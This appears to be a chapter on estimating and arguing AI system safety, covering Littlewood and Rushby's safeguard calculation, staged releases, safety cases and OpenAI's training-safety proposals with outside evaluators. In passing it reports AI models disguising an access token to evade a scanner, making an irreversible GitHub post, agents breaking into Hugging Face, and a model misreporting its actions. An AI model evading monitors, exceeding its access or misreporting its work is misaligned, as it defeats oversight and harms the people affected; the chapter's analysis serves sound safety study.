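Bev Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby found a case in which two small probabilities can safely be multiplied. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that their method applies to a complicated main system with a very simple safeguard behind it. The safeguard only has to put everything into a safe state when the main system fails dangerously. Nobody would claim that the main system is perfect, but the safeguard may be, meaning that it never fails under its conditions of use.

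Let p be the main system's failure rate and q the probability that the safeguard is imperfect. Harm requires both to fail on the same input, and a perfect safeguard never fails, so harm requires the main system to fail and the safeguard to be imperfect. Whether the safeguard is imperfect does not depend on the input, because it is a fact about the program that was settled before the input arrived. Hard inputs, which made Knight and Leveson's versions fail together, therefore can't make these two events coincide, and the probability of both is p × q. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, that an imperfect safeguard fails every time the main system does, so p × q is an upper bound on the probability of harm.

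The coding assistant could have a safeguard of perhaps 30 lines of code. Before the assistant saves a file, it checks whether the new version is missing any lines that the edit did not list as deletions. If so, the safeguard keeps the original file and alerts a person. Suppose the assistant cuts off a file once in 50,000 tasks and the developers put the chance of a flaw in the safeguard at 1%. The probability of losing a file on any one task is then at most one in 5 million. Showing this by counting losses would take 15 million tests without a lost file.

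For irreversible harm the benefit is larger, because the 1% doubt applies once to all uses together, rather than separately to each. Over a billion tasks, there is a 99% chance of losing no files this way and a 1% chance of losing up to 20,000, which makes the expected loss up to 200 files. The chance of ever losing a file this way is therefore at most 1%, however many tasks the assistant handles and however often it rewrites itself. This holds only if the assistant can't change the safeguard or the conditions the safeguard depends on. A proof about 30 unchanging lines is also far easier to get than the proofs about whole modifications that proof-based gates need.

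The method instead assumes independence between an assessor's beliefs about p and q, since nobody knows their exact values. Multiplying the two averages is correct only if learning that one is worse than expected would not change the assessor's view of the other. The book chapter expresses doubt that this is usually true. For example, if the developers misunderstood how some old files mark the end of a line, both the assistant and its safeguard might miscount the lines in those files.

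Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding C, the assessor's estimate of the probability that a common cause defeats both parts at once:

probability of harm = C + (1 − C) × p × q.

According to the chapter, the British nuclear industry does not accept claims of a probability below one in 100,000 for common-cause faults. With C at that limit and both p and q at one in 1,000, the total is about 1.1 in 100,000, and the common cause makes up about nine-tenths of it. A safeguard ten times less likely to be flawed would lower the total only to 1.01 in 100,000, because the largest uncertainty dominates the result, as it does with doubt about an argument.

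Finding a value for q is the hardest part. In *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems*, Zhao (2016) writes that perfection is possible for sufficiently simple software but never certain. He also distinguishes the share of similar programs that are perfect from someone's confidence in one particular program. By the rule of three, showing from past experience that fewer than one such program in 1,000 is flawed would take 3,000 similar programs, all known to be perfect. No team has a record like that, so a small q has to come from a proof or an exhaustive test, plus a judgement that the specification is right. The chapter describes a q of one in 1,000 as attainable, which seems optimistic for anything much larger than the line check.

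Many harms are also too complicated for a simple program to recognise. A few lines of code can count missing lines, but judging whether a paragraph of chemistry advice is dangerous takes something like another language model, which is very unlikely to be perfect. Even a safeguard that is perfect for ordinary commands may fail on commands that a capable main system has designed to get past it. For example, the long-running model that OpenAI described disguised an access token to get past a scanner.

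### Growing use in steps

Developers can also let a system's record in limited use support a slightly larger release. The calculation needs some confidence to start from. Suppose the developers are 90% sure that a new version has no defect that causes the failure they fear, and know nothing about the failure rate p if it does have one. After n uses without a failure, the probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is

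0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − p)ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − p)ⁿ].

The denominator is the probability of a clean record so far, and the numerator is the probability of a clean record followed by a failure. If p is high, the defect would probably have caused a failure already. If p is very low, it probably won't cause one in the next stage either. The table uses the most dangerous value of p, which lies in between.

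| Length of the next stage | Highest chance of a failure in it |
|---|---|
| Any length, with no record yet | 10% |
| Ten times the record so far | 7.3% |
| Equal to the record so far | 2.6% |
| A tenth of the record so far | 0.4% |

A developer with no prior confidence, using a uniform prior, would expect a 50% chance of failure in a next stage as long as the record so far. Prior confidence of 90% lowers that chance to 2.6%, so the developers need good grounds for that confidence. But they don't need to show that the failure rate is extremely low before taking a modest next step.

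Expanding use in steps means that any failure is likely to occur while less is at stake, but it doesn't lower the chance that the version will ever fail, which can still be as high as 10%. Developers can reduce the stakes further by limiting what the system may do. At first the coding assistant might only suggest edits for a person to apply, then edit copies of files, and only later change the originals. But each new permission changes the conditions of use, so a month of suggestions without a failure is little evidence of what the assistant will do when it can overwrite files.

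Being able to undo a failure also helps. Suppose customers' original files stay in storage for 30 days, and customers notice 99% of damaged files in that time. Only one damaged file in 100 is then lost for good. In the earlier example of a billion tasks and ten tolerated losses, the assistant can damage 1,000 files instead of ten, and the clean tests required fall from 300 million to 3 million. Developers can also undo a modification. If they return to the previous version, its record applies again because that version is the one running. But some actions cannot be undone, such as the GitHub post by OpenAI's long-running model.

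OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar process, in which a model moves from research in restricted environments to use by employees and then to public release. A safety review comes before each move. The company relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, a failure common enough for tests to find.

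David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, left the company this autumn and criticized this approach. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he argued that the company fixes problems only after they emerge, and that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do more harm than any nuclear meltdown. He wants AI companies to learn from aviation and nuclear engineering, which build in far more redundancy. His objection is right for any failure that developers could not survive at the first stage of a gradual release, because they can learn only from failures they can recover from.

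Frequent self-modification undermines the method further. Each new version starts with no track record, so an assistant that rewrites itself every night is always on the top row of the table. If each version has an independent 10% chance of being defective, the chance that at least one of a month's 30 versions is defective is about 96%. Developers would have to be able to undo almost anything the assistant does in the first stage.

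### Writing the argument down

All these substitutes depend on assumptions, which a *safety case* can set out. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use such reports. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to deployment in a given context.

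A safety case for the coding assistant might claim that customers will permanently lose at most ten files a year. It would support that claim with smaller ones: that the assistant damages few files (random tests), that the line check has no flaw (a proof and a reading of the code), that customers notice damage in time (a trial with deliberately damaged files), and that the assistant cannot alter the line check or delete the stored originals (a review of its permissions). The safety case adds no new evidence, but it helps critics see which claim is weakest and challenge it.

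Anthropic published sketches of such arguments in 2024. It thought it probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world, and aimed instead for a clear, checkable argument that would ideally bound the probability of catastrophe. The sketches give no bounds, and Anthropic noted that a full case could run to hundreds of pages.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that safety cases transfer easily to advanced AI. An engineer begins a safety case by defining the system's boundary and the environment it will work in, usually considering intended use rather than attacks. Long argues that doing this for a highly capable AI system soon runs into unsolved scientific problems. Self-modification makes the boundary hard to define. If the assistant writes new tools and connects to new services, parts of its former environment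 become parts of the system, and the safety case no longer describes the system accurately.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, applies the idea of a safety case to a system that is still changing. It proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI is a developer making this proposal for its own work. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

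The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes technical guidelines for the model's behaviour, containment and monitoring. People and AI agents would review the training data, and the programs that score the model would penalise attempts to cheat. Developers would track how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and too high a rate would block further progress. They would also have partly trained versions of the model attack its sandbox to find gaps. Records of what agents do would go into storage that nobody can edit, and a monitor would alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it did harm. The guidelines cover only training, so releasing a model would need a separate argument.

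Other parts concern the company's decisions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists written dissents that describe how a run could go wrong, approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and the ability to pause a run or return to an earlier version. The blogger would welcome all of these but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. The blogger also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would also make the failure rate easier to estimate, since attempts are more frequent than successes and so provide more data.

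The guidelines mostly list good practices and do not yet connect them to a numerical estimate of risk. A monitor that pauses bad runs lowers the risk by an amount that depends on the share of bad actions it misses, including kinds nobody has planted to test it. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that it does not depend on any one, and says the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face showed why sandboxing alone is not enough. Knight and Leveson's result applies to such layers too. If one unusual behaviour gets past both the sandbox and the monitor, multiplying their miss rates greatly underestimates the risk.

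On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments are to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for covertly working against their developers, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. Only the last claim could still protect against behaviour that has never occurred, but it is the hardest to test because there may be no real cases to detect.

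The blogger says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.
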